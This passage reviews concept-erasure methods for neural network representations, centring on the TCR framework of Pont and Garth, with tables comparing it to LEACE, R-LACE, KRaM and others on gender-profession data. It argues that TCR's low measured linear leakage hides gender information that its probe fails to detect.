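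*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) puts most of these methods into one framework, called TCR. TCR scores how strongly the vectors encode each concept and, for each pair of concepts, how much erasing one harms the other. It uses a tool from topology to summarise these scores as a set of points. The user specifies where the points should be, for example with gender at zero and profession unchanged, and TCR trains an edit to move them there.

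Different choices of score reproduce existing methods:

| Method | What carries over | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE and SPLINCE | The constraints on covariance | The requirement of the smallest change must be added separately |
| R-LACE | The objective | One binary concept, log loss, a linear probe and the same set of allowed matrices |
| LEOPARD | The training loss | The same form of projection and the same penalty |
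| KRaM | The objective | Normalised vectors and two scores, one for the kernelised rate and one for the volume |
| Obliviator | The quantities it raises and lowers | The framework sets target values for what Obliviator maximises |
| INLP | Only a similar procedure | INLP deletes each probe's direction, while TCR takes small steps |

For R-LACE, the score is the loss of the best constant predictor minus the loss of the best linear probe. The constant predictor's loss doesn't depend on the edit, so lowering the score to zero is the same as raising the probe's loss as far as possible. This is the projection game in which the projection is chosen before the probe.

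These results are correct but weaker than the term "special case" suggests. They concern only objectives, so they don't show that TCR and the original method would find the same edit, and they don't transfer guarantees from one method to another. They also hold the scores for pairs of concepts fixed, so the topology has no effect. The framework allows almost any score, and the score used for KRaM is a constant minus KRaM's objective. Pont and Garth respond that they used only quantities with an independent statistical meaning, which is more convincing for R-LACE and LEACE than for KRaM.

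Their experiments are more useful for comparing methods because they test INLP, R-LACE, LEACE, LEOPARD, KRaM and Obliviator under one protocol, but they leave out SAL. They used three sets of BERT text vectors and one set of image vectors, all reduced to 128 dimensions. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best main-task results on validation data while keeping linear leakage below 10%. Leakage is twice the probe's balanced accuracy, minus one, so 0 means chance and 100% means perfect prediction.

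The table shows results for biographies of surgeons and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Edit | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy | Nonlinear leakage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 96.8 | 98.9 | – |
| INLP | 59.5 | 71.7 | 93.6 | 5.6 |
| LEACE | 59.5 | 76.6 | 98.1 | 0.03 |
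| R-LACE | 59.5 | 76.6 | 98.0 | 65 |
| LEOPARD | 59.5 | 76.6 | 98.0 | 47 |
| KRaM | 44.0 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 37 |
| Obliviator | 58.2 | 75.1 | 93.4 | 93 |
| TCR | 86.5 | 92.7 | 97.8 | 10 |

R-LACE had the same accuracy as LEACE, as expected from the theorem about equal class means, but took about 2,000 times as long. LEOPARD's result was also almost identical to LEACE's. The selection rule favours high main-task accuracy and checks only linear leakage, so it probably chose settings under which LEOPARD deleted little beyond the difference between the class means. The same rule would favour stopping Obliviator early. This comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well LEOPARD and Obliviator can erase a concept nonlinearly.

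Using TCR to separate the task from the concept before applying another method also raised worst-group accuracy, by an average of 21.9 points over the seven methods and four data sets. But the figures for surgeons and nurses show that TCR did not remove gender, even though its own result looks like a large improvement. About 90% of one gender work in one of the two professions and 87% of the other gender work in the other, so a classifier whose decisions were independent of gender could be at most 69% accurate on this test set, while TCR's classifier is 92.7% accurate.

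TCR's gender probe was nevertheless close to chance, with a linear leakage of 1.9%. The profession classifier, also linear, was right for at least 86.5% of each of the four groups. Guessing gender from its output would give a balanced accuracy of at least 76%, a leakage of more than 50%. So an accurate linear rule for gender exists, but training the probe did not find it.

Logistic regression can miss such a rule when the rule makes a few very confident mistakes, as in the outlier example from *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. TCR trains a nonlinear network to stop logistic regression from improving on a constant guess. The network could do this by moving the exceptions, such as nurses of the less common gender, far to the wrong side. Pont and Garth warn that preserving a correlated task may keep the concept predictable. They describe their gains as better task performance at the same linear leakage,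 not complete removal.
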